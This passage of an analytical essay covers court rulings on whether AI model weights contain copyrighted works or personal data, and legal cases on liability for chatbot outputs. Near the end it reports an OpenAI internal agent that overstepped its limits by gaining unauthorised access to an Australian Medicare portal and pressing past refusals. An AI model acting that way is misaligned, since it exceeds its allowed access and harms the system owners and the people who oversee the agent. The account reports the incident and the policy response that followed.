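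Sometimes the user does share the pretence. A novelist who asks a chatbot for a blackmailer's letter knows that the threats are part of a story, so she can't complain that they are menacing. But if the chatbot has access to her email and sends the letter to her neighbour, the neighbour receives a real threat.

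## Court rulings on whether a model contains the works it was trained on

When a chatbot recites a song lyric, the songwriter wants to know whether a company has copied her work. The company makes copies when it collects training texts, and it may make another when its chatbot shows the lyric to a user. Courts have recently had to decide whether the finished weights are also a copy. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions a week apart.

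The songwriter gains a lot if the weights count as a copy. Every server that holds the model then holds her lyric, and anyone who distributes the model distributes the lyric, even if no user ever asks for it. If the weights contain only learned patterns, she has to challenge either the training, which may have taken place in a country with more permissive laws, or particular outputs, which the company can block.

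### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, a British company whose model Stable Diffusion makes pictures from written descriptions. Stability had trained the model on millions of images from the internet, including some of Getty's.

Getty dropped much of its copyright case before the judgment. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, Getty gave up the claim about training because the training had no link to the United Kingdom, and the claim about outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. It still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. British law can treat an article made abroad as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright.

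Getty argued that making the weights would have infringed its copyright, as William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains. It did not argue that the weights contained its photographs. By that reasoning, a book of film criticism could be an infringing copy if the critic pirated the films while writing it.

The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, can be an "article", but held that the weights in this case were not an infringing copy. In a passage that Wiggin (2025) quotes, she wrote that exposure to the images alters the weights during training, but that the finished model stores none of the images. She called the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

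That finding decided the claim. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that the judge counted downloads of the model in Britain as importation. She also found that if the model had been an infringing copy, Stability would have known or had reason to know it. Stability would therefore probably have lost if she had found that the model stored the works it was trained on.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025, as Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI* reports. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

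### 220 terabytes and 3.44 gigabytes

The sizes of the training data and the weights in the London case seem to support the judge. The training images took up about 220 terabytes, while the weights take up 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times less. If every image had an equal share of the weights, a 500-kilobyte photograph would get about eight bytes, enough for an eight-letter word but too little to reconstruct that particular photograph.

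But the shares don't have to be equal, just as they aren't for novels in a language model. A 3.44-gigabyte file could hold nearly 7,000 such photographs at full size, or nearly 70,000 at a tenth of the size, if it held nothing else. So the model can't have stored more than a tiny fraction of its training images, but the comparison doesn't rule out any particular image.

Lyrics also need much less space than photographs. If ordinary prose takes about 3.3 bits per token, a 200-word lyric in English needs about 110 bytes. The London ruling concerned an image model and the Munich ruling a language model, so each court could be right about the model it considered.

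### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, found that ChatGPT would recite lyrics by its members. Its lawsuit covered nine songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that GEMA typed simple requests, such as one for the chorus of "Atemlos", and compared the answers with the originals. Some matched exactly and others differed slightly.

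Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich* reports OpenAI's argument that its models reflect statistical patterns and do not store specific texts. OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT only strings together the most likely words, so the same request can get different answers. The court thought it could leave open exactly how memorisation works. What mattered was that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model and thus embodied", as translated in Mondaq's *Munich Court Finds Copyright Infringement Of Song Lyrics 'Memorised' By ChatGPT*.

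This test fits the extraction research well, since researchers also infer what the weights hold from the model's output. It makes no difference to the songwriter whether we call what the weights hold a text or a very specific pattern. According to Mondaq, the tokens in memorised content had very high probabilities, often close to 100 per cent, so random sampling does little to alter the lyric.

One output infringed copyright although it reproduced only 15 words. Ahmed and colleagues would not have counted it, because they counted only stretches of at least 100 words when they extracted novels. A short match is weaker evidence of memorisation than a long one, but it can still be strong. Fifteen English words are about twenty tokens, and a model that gave each token a probability of 0.1 would produce the whole sequence about once in 10^20 attempts. This calculation is less persuasive for phrases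 that appear in many songs.

OpenAI also described such recitations as a rare bug that it was continuously working on. The court thought the examples were unlikely to be accidents.

The company's main legal defence was an exception in EU law for text and data mining. The exception lets people copy works they have lawful access to for computer analysis, unless the owner has opted out. The court accepted that the exception covers collecting and converting training texts, but held that it doesn't cover lyrics that end up in the model, because those copies are not preparation for any analysis.

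The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and in their outputs. It also ordered the company to disclose how much it had used and earned from the lyrics, and to pay damages. The court can fine OpenAI up to €250,000 for each violation. GEMA lost only on a claim that ChatGPT had harmed the songwriters by crediting them with altered lyrics. OpenAI appealed. On 31 July 2026, the day of the Suno judgment, taz's *Klage der Gema* reported that the higher court had not yet decided.

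### How far London and Munich conflict

The two rulings are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. GEMA showed the Munich court lyrics that the model had output, while Getty had not claimed that the model contained its photographs. The courts also applied different laws. The Munich court applied an EU rule on reproduction "in any form", and the London court had to interpret a British rule about dealing in infringing copies.

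But the courts do disagree about what follows from how a model learns. Smith described the weights as the product of learned patterns and gave this as a reason that they store no works. The same description applies to every language model, including one that can recite nearly all of *1984*, so it can't be used to determine whether a given work is in the weights. That depends on what the patterns can produce. If Getty had recovered one of its photographs with a short prompt, the Munich court would probably have treated that as proof of storage, but it isn't clear whether Smith would have.

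Scholars also disagree about this. Okoń says in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* that most German and international authors regard memorisation as reproduction. A minority, including Leistner and Antoine, deny this because nobody can identify a specific work within the parameters. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, which criticises the Munich ruling, similarly stresses that nobody can open a model and read a song in it.

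Interpretability research supports the factual part of this objection, since even a single fact seems to depend on weights in many places. The legal conclusion doesn't follow so easily, because we say that a compressed or encrypted file contains a song if ordinary software can play it, even though nobody can read the song in the file. The objection would be stronger if people already had to know the lyric to get it out of the model.

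### GEMA v Suno

In July 2026, the same Munich judges applied their reasoning to melodies in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose model turns a short description into a finished song. The case concerned six compositions, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the music of "Atemlos". The lyrics were not at issue this time, according to the court's press release, reprinted in DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO*.

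Suno had trained on the six recordings, which it had taken from YouTube by getting around a technical barrier against downloads. To test the model, GEMA entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, without specifying the melody, harmony or rhythm. GEMA entered each prompt between 4 and 176 times, according to Conventus Law.

The court concluded that a melody resembling the original came from the model after ruling out the other two sources it considered, chance and the prompt. It ruled out chance because the songs were long and complex. It ruled out the prompt because, although lyrics influence where the stresses fall, composers can set the same words to entirely different tunes.

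Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the results. The court replied that repeating a prompt does not steer the model, because the input, the weights and the probabilities stay the same. This is correct, and a rare match is compatible with memorisation. But a chance match also becomes more likely over 176 attempts. This hardly matters for a long melody, but it could for a short refrain, and a control test with songs the model was not trained on would have helped. The court refused to appoint an expert, partly because Suno had offered no alternative explanation.

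Suno also made a version of the size argument, saying its model's parameters could not hold even 1 per cent of the training data. The court answered that GEMA's claim concerned only six works, and that models tend to retain works that appear often in their training data. This answer is sound, because Suno trained on millions of recordings, and 0.1 per cent of even one million is a thousand songs.

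The court compared the model to a progressive JPEG, which scatters the information about a picture through the file, and to an MP3, which discards sounds that people can't hear. It reasoned that scattered and incomplete information can still be a copy, so it did not require an exact match as long as the model had kept part of what makes the composition original. Chiang had used the JPEG comparison to make nearly the opposite point, explaining why ChatGPT would not reproduce exact text.

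Suno could not rely on the exception for data mining, because it had circumvented the barrier and because the exception does not cover memorised works. The court added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. That would affect almost every developer of large models, since some memorisation is normal.

The court applied American law to the training in the United States, and the finding counted against Suno under that law too. Two California judges had accepted in 2025 that training language models on books was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. The Munich court said those cases were different because the training material had not substantially reappeared in the models' outputs, whereas Suno's model reproduced recognisable songs. It did not decide whether the weights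 are a copy under American law. Suno can appeal the ruling.

### Whether the provider or the user makes the copy

OpenAI had argued that users alone are responsible for what ChatGPT produces. According to the law firm CMS, the court instead held OpenAI responsible as the developer and provider of the models. Meese explains that responsibility depended on who had control. A user could take over control by provoking an output, but not by making a simple request.

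The court attributed the copy to Suno rather than the user because Suno had selected the training works, designed the model and run it. A user who asks for the chorus of "Atemlos" does want a copy and chooses which song to copy, but a jukebox customer also chooses the song without having stocked the machine.

The evidence that a work is in the weights also helps to show who is responsible for the output. If the user gives only a song's title and the model returns the lyrics, the user cannot have supplied the words. The user contributes much more by pasting in most of a song and correcting the model until it completes the rest. Some legal scholars think the user's contribution matters so much that extracting a work from a model does not by itself prove that the model contains a copy.

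A long prompt can weaken the evidence that a model contains a work, but any words that the user did not supply and the model could not plausibly have guessed must still come from the weights. A determined user may be to blame for an output without being responsible for the memorisation that made it possible.

Conventus Law notes that the Suno ruling leaves providers a way to avoid direct liability. The court held Suno directly liable because its model had memorised the works and reproduced them in response to open-ended prompts. If a model produces a protected work only after heavy steering, a court might treat its provider as an intermediary, and would then have to establish separately that the provider played a central role and acted intentionally. Lawyers will probably often dispute which prompts are open-ended.

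### Szpunar's opinion in Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle part of the disagreement for EU countries. In its first case about generative AI, the Hungarian publisher Like Company says that Google used its articles to train Gemini and reproduced them in Gemini's answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, published his opinion on 3 November 2026. It does not bind the judges, but they follow such opinions more often than not.

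In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training. His reasons were that there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that the special right of press publishers covers only "online use", which in his view does not include training.

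Szpunar nevertheless discusses these hypothetical questions at length in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), but warns that some of his views on them are provisional. He discusses the trained model under a heading which states that training involves reproducing protected works. He then asks whether the exception for data mining permits reproductions made for training. According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), he answers that it does in principle, provided that the developer had lawful access and the owner had not opted out. Exceptional cases could still fall outside the exception.

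If the court agreed, developers would have less reason to deny that training copies works, because a copy that an exception permits does not infringe copyright. The Munich court's suggestion that unavoidable memorisation takes training out of the exception entirely would also be hard to maintain. Judges would still have to decide whether the exception protects a developer whose finished model reproduces a particular song on request, because permission to train doesn't obviously include permission to keep a usable copy afterwards.

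The questions Szpunar wants the court to answer concern articles that Gemini retrieves from the web while responding. These articles reach the model through its context, just as the refund policy reaches the shop's chatbot, so they can appear in an answer even if the weights contain nothing about them. *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Landauro and Foo, 2026) quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that Gemini learns linguistic patterns and creates original outputs instead of replicating content. That reply is relevant to a claim about the weights, but it doesn't address what the system does with an article it has just fetched.

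Szpunar proposes comparing the answer with the article. Anyone may report the facts, but an answer can infringe the publisher's right if the article's form of expression remains so recognisable that users no longer need to read the original. A paraphrase can still infringe. Bypassing a paywall can also make the use unlawful, whatever the answer looks like.

In Szpunar's view, the provider is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if it has failed to take adequate measures against it. According to Hannes Snellman, he sees no apparent infringement in Like Company's own example, though the Hungarian court has to decide that. Occasional accidents would not be decisive under his test. The Munich court was stricter and held Suno liable even though a matching song might appear only once in 176 attempts.

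### What American courts may decide

American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of a work it has memorised. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper argue in *The Files are in the Computer* (2025) that it is. They start from the US Copyright Act, which defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or "with the aid of a machine or device". Under this definition, a DVD of a film is a copy even though people need a player to watch it.

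If a model has memorised part of a work, information about that part must be in the weights, and the hardware that holds them meets the definition of a copy. Cooper and Grimmelmann stress that memorisation happens during training. A person who later extracts the text reveals something about the model but does not put the text there. A filter that blocks the output leaves the weights unchanged.

Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument applies to one work at a time. A model that can recite *1984* could be a copy of that book without being a copy of a novel it retains only as a vague summary. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on the broader claim that a trained model infringes the copyright in any work used to train it. TechnoLlama's *Persistence of memorization* describes that claim and says it treats models like storage devices that distribute copies. Cooper and Grimmelmann also leave open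 whether a copy in the weights is lawful, since fair use might permit it.

In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026), the law professor Mark Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They think the statute and earlier cases offer little help, because judges have never had to decide whether an object that might or might not produce a work counts as a copy of it. Lemley discloses that he used to represent AI companies in several of the cases they discuss.

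The two approaches give different results for text that is present but hard to extract, such as the book passages that post-training hid in Llama 3.1 405B and fine-tuning brought back. In Cooper and Grimmelmann's view, the model was a copy of those passages throughout. A court that asks about ease of extraction might say that the model stopped being a copy when post-training hid the text, or that it remained one because many people can afford the fine-tuning.

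The test also needs a limit on how much effort counts as "straightforward." A person typing prompts by hand may give up after ten attempts, while a program can easily make two hundred. An unchanged file could become a copy when someone discovers a better extraction method. But the practical test would spare a developer from liability for a passage that only a research team could recover after months of work. Lemley and Cooper themselves find the likely result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law.

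### Personal data in the weights

Data protection law raises a similar question about facts. People in the EU can ask a company to correct or delete their personal data, so it matters whether a company that holds a model also holds data about the people mentioned in the model's training texts.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not contain personal data. Its discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, said that models contain pieces of words and the mathematical relationships between them, which do not identify anyone. On this view, a company that only stores a model is not processing personal data, and people can exercise their rights only over the inputs and outputs of the system that uses it. A company could also lawfully use a model even if its developer had broken data protection law during training.

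The weakness of this argument is that information can lie in a combination of parts. A photograph may identify a person even though no single pixel does. If a model reliably gives a private person's address when someone types her name, it's hard to see why the size of the tokens should matter.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, was more cautious in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024. It said that authorities cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must examine each case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through prompts, by any means they are reasonably likely to use. If a model meets that standard, unlawful training should not affect its later use. If it does not, a company that adopts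 the model should check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully.

This standard is stricter than the one Lemley and Cooper expect in copyright cases. An address that appears once in 200 attempts may not be straightforward to extract, but the likelihood of obtaining it is not insignificant. Copyright protects the way a biographer describes someone's illness, while data protection law covers the fact that the person is ill, however the model words it. A model could therefore hold personal data about someone without holding a copy of any text about them.

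Later decisions have not settled the matter. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, because it accepted that the company had a legitimate interest in doing so. That reasoning does not address whether the data remains in the finished model.

In September 2025, in a case that did not involve AI, the EU's Court of Justice held that data with the names removed can be personal data for one recipient but not for another, depending on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. Lawyers might argue that a model's weights are likewise personal data for a developer that still has the training texts, but not for a shop that rents the model. The argument would fail if the shop's customers could get someone's address by typing her name.

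## Legal cases on who answers for what a chatbot says or does

The false promise about the headphones closely resembles a real case. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about flights. It told him that he could buy a ticket straight away and claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow such refunds after a trip. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took it to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

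### Moffatt v Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", as quoted on Barry Sookman's blog. This well-known phrase was the tribunal's reading of the argument, and the airline may not have meant that. The argument was weak even without that reading, because a business is normally responsible for what its agents say on its behalf.

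The tribunal described the chatbot as interactive but "still just a part of Air Canada's website". To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its information was wrong, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money. According to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*, the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal also thought it unreasonable to expect visitors to check one part of a website against another. This largely undermines Fenoglio's idea that users share the duty to check, at least for customers like Moffatt. The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in total.

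We learn from the decision who pays, but very little about what a chatbot is. Apparently nobody gave evidence about how this one worked or who had programmed it. It answered Moffatt in the month that ChatGPT came out, so it may not have been a language model. The airline would probably also have had to pay if an employee, who is an agent by any definition, had given him the same wrong answer. Since the result would probably have been the same for a web page, a chatbot and a person, we can't use it to decide whether a chatbot is more like a web page or a person.

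### Walters v OpenAI

In May 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl used ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit that did not involve Mark Walters, an American radio host. ChatGPT wrote that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement, as Covington's *Georgia court dismisses defamation suit against AI developer OpenAI* (2025) recounts. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

Walters argued that this was a false statement of fact and that OpenAI was responsible for it. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is a tool that makes mistakes and comes with warnings about them. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company in May 2025. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, and she relied partly on the warnings, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit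 Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports that Walters had also failed to show that Riehl believed the accusation.

OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn list two further grounds on which they won, that Walters could not recover damages and that he could not prove any fault. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) described him as a nationally known public figure. In American law, a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Actual malice depends on somebody's state of mind, and presumably nobody at OpenAI had seen the sentence before Riehl did. An interpretationist might ask whether ChatGPT itself knew the statement was false, but the case depended on the company's fault, and Cason did not find even negligence.

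Moffatt and Riehl both received a false statement from a chatbot. Moffatt had good reason to trust an airline about its own fares, and he lost money by doing so. Riehl was shown warnings and apparently never believed what he read. The cases therefore ended differently more because of the two readers and the strict rules for public figures than because of any difference between the two systems.

For the same reason, Cason's ruling may not help a company whose users do believe the output. In 2025, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI-written search summary that said the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after reading it. If it can prove that, Google will struggle to argue that nobody took the summary seriously. A general warning is also hard to reconcile with how companies sell these products, since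 few people would use a search summary they had to assume was false.

### Garcia v Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the American free-speech group FIRE, describes the chatbot as inspired by *Game of Thrones*. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its two founders and Google.

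Character Technologies compared the chatbot's output to books, films and video games, according to the website swspeech.pages.dev, and argued that the First Amendment protected it. Garcia's side described the system as a dangerously designed product. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), her lawyers said the core issue was whether the underlying language model is "a defective product".

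In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to a news report on Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment website. Futurism quotes her as saying that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". OpenAI had given the Munich court a similar description of ChatGPT, saying that it only strings together the most likely words, to deny that its model stored song lyrics. This description can help one developer in a copyright case and hurt another that wants the free-speech protection authors get.

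Conway did allow the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech". That right may not depend on there being a speaker, so a court could protect a reader's access to a text without deciding whether the developer, the model or the character was expressing anything.

On the other main question, she accepted that the app was a product, but only for claims about defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Her distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check, which has nothing to do with what a character says. It is harder to apply to Garcia's allegation that the program presented itself as a real person and a lover. Developers shape a character's manner through training and instructions, so a tendency to declare love can be a design decision, but users encounter it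 only in what the character says.

FIRE criticised Conway's treatment of the First Amendment as cursory. The law professor Eric Goldman warned on his blog, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. Nobody had yet proved that the app was defective or that a defect caused the death. The case settled on 7 January 2026, according to swspeech.pages.dev, so no jury decided either question and no court held anyone responsible.

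Other families have brought similar claims. In August 2025, the parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California over his suicide, and the company answered that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. With that defence, OpenAI treats the chatbot as a tool and focuses on the person using it. The defence is less convincing if, as such lawsuits typically allege, the developer could foresee the misuse and designed the product to keep vulnerable people talking.

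### Section 230 and the difference between hosting and writing

An American website is usually not liable for what its users post. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 forbids treating an online service provider as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. If a customer posts a lie about a plumber on a review site, the plumber can sue the customer but generally not the site. Search engines have the same protection when they display extracts from other people's pages.

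The protection depends on the content coming from somebody else. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a company can lose its protection by contributing to the content. In a 2008 case, a federal appeals court refused to protect the housing website Roommates.com for requiring users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, because the site's questions had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory content. The court did protect the site for what users wrote in an open comments box.

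A chatbot looks much like a search engine when it quotes a newspaper article it has just retrieved, but not when it produces a sentence that no other person supplied, such as the one accusing Walters of embezzlement. Justice Neil Gorsuch made roughly this distinction in 2023, during Supreme Court oral argument in a case about YouTube's recommendations. He suggested that an AI system that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting and digesting other people's content, and so falls outside the protection of Section 230. His remark is not binding. Two of the law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said it does not cover generative AI.

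A developer could answer with a version of the library view and argue that the model only rearranged and passed on what other people supplied in the training texts and the prompt. But Section 230 is about who supplied the information, and a new sentence can make a claim that appears in none of those texts. The developer might also hesitate to make this argument, because attributing more of an output to the training texts gives the people who wrote them more reason to ask whether it copied their work.

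Responsibility is hardest to assign for summaries of web pages. If Google had accurately summarised a newspaper's false report about Wolf River, it could plausibly say that the newspaper was the source of the falsehood. But Wolf River says that none of the pages Google cited contained the claim. A court could compare the summary with its sources, as Szpunar proposes for copyright. A close match would strengthen the defence against a defamation claim but weaken the defence against a copyright claim.

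The courts in Walters and Garcia did not rule on these questions. OpenAI won Walters under ordinary defamation law, and Judge Conway's order in Garcia concerned free speech and product liability.

### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants from using the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada. Under Assembly Bill 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

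The rest of the section still allows defendants to present any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was also at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban doesn't make anyone automatically liable, because a plaintiff still has to prove a claim such as negligence.

A Californian shop sued over its chatbot's refund promise can't defend itself by saying that the chatbot made the promise on its own initiative. It can say that it tested the chatbot carefully and could not have foreseen this answer, or that the developer had hidden a known fault. Much of the responsibility gap that worried Matthias therefore remains, since his argument was about harms that nobody could predict. Lawyers may also restate the forbidden defence as a permitted one, because the same evidence could support both "the system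 acted autonomously" and "we could not have predicted what the system would do".

California's law does not depend on denying that AI systems are autonomous. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* reproduces the law's definition of AI as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs. Philosophers could accept the law whether they think coding agents are genuine agents or just elaborate machines. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)*, lists a federation of labour unions among its supporters and the California Chamber of Commerce among its opponents, so the bill's critics evidently thought it would matter in practice.

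### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes further by making manufacturers liable for some kinds of harm from defective products, including software, without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date set by a correction in May 2026.

The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) mentions AI systems by name. The rules apply whether the software runs on the customer's device or on a remote server, and the company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

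An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider the product's foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users, and any ability it has to keep learning after its release. They don't have to consider whether the developer was careless.

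Few customers could explain what went wrong inside a network with billions of weights, so the directive eases the burden of proof. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. An attribution graph might one day serve as evidence in such a case, but the claimant could win without one.

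Companies keep some defences, including one for defects that no one could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. This resembles Matthias's case of unpredictable harm, but the test is the state of scientific knowledge, so a developer's own ignorance is not enough. A developer whose model gave violent advice after training on insecure code might have used this defence before researchers discovered the effect.

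A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market also becomes a manufacturer. That could include a company that fine-tunes an open model in a way that creates a new hazard. Companies can't use their terms of service to exclude liability to an injured person. The manufacturer owes full compensation even if someone else's conduct contributed to the damage, although a court may reduce the sum if the injured person was at fault.

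The directive would not have helped Moffatt or the customer with the headphones, because both lost only money. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. Under the preamble, pure economic loss, discrimination and invasions of privacy don't trigger liability by themselves, so victims have to rely on other laws.

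The law is less clear when a chatbot's bad advice injures someone. Under the preamble, information such as e-books and media files does not count as a "product". The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar result in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

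If a chatbot tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible, its developer could cite the horseradish case and argue that information caused the harm. The user could reply that the information came from running software, that AI systems are products, and that this one was unsafe because it gives confident advice about mushrooms it can't identify. The user's argument seems better to me when the same fault affects many answers, but judges will have to decide how to distinguish a software defect from mere misinformation. Conway drew a similar line between an app and the ideas expressed in it, and courts in both places may find that line hard to apply to a system that generates its own text.

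### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare data portal

In the cases so far, the harm came from words that somebody read. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent caused harm in steps that no user saw, between receiving its instruction and giving its answer. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the company had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data, including aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

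OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. It told the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach more than a week later.

"Our models took actions we did not intend," OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The company acknowledged the models as its own but presented them as the ones that acted. The Australian government used similar language. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for a review described a model "undertaking mis-aligned activity", and a press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) called it "a rogue AI agent".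 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports.

Albanese nevertheless took his complaint to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and criticised the company for taking so long to tell the government. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Ministers described the software almost as a burglar but treated the company as the party that had to explain itself. Identifying that party was easier than it might be in other cases because OpenAI had built the agent, set its task and run it. If a customer had set the task, ministers could have looked to at least two parties for an explanation.

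In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, Dana McKay of RMIT University called the word "misaligned" a bit disingenuous, because models "are programmed to overcome obstacles". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales wanted Australia to prosecute OpenAI. In the same article, the lawyer Blaine Hattie said this would be difficult because an agent has no legal personality, so the law can't attribute intent or knowledge to it. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company or person who deployed the agent had the required intent or knowledge, even though the agent may have done something they neither directed nor foresaw.

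No prosecution has followed. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

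On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, including one to consider making reports of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents mandatory. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they would welcome a narrower duty to report data breaches by their own agents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Officials will also consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply to a company that develops a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and does not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027.

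The proposed offence would deal with Hattie's difficulty by requiring a prosecutor to prove that the company took too few precautions, rather than that someone there intended a break-in. The court would not have to decide whether the agent had intentions of its own. Much would depend on what counts as a reasonable step. Walsh suggested disconnecting the computer from the internet, but the agent's task was to do research online. A court might expect the company to restrict which sites an agent can reach, or to stop it when a site refuses access. It would also have to decide how quickly a company that carries out billions of runs should notice when one goes wrong.

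## Experiments on people: how wording shifts credit and blame

After the Medicare breach, an Australian press release called OpenAI's software a rogue agent. Barandiaran and Almendros worry that the word "agent" misplaces human responsibility. Psychologists can test this by giving people different descriptions of the same event and comparing whom they blame.

### A portrait by a tool or by an artist

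In October 2018, Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a software-generated portrait, for $432,500, over forty times its estimate. The auction house announced that the portrait was "not the product of a human mind". All the money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that had selected, printed and marketed the picture, and none to Robbie Barrat, a nineteen-year-old whose published code Obvious had apparently reused with few changes.

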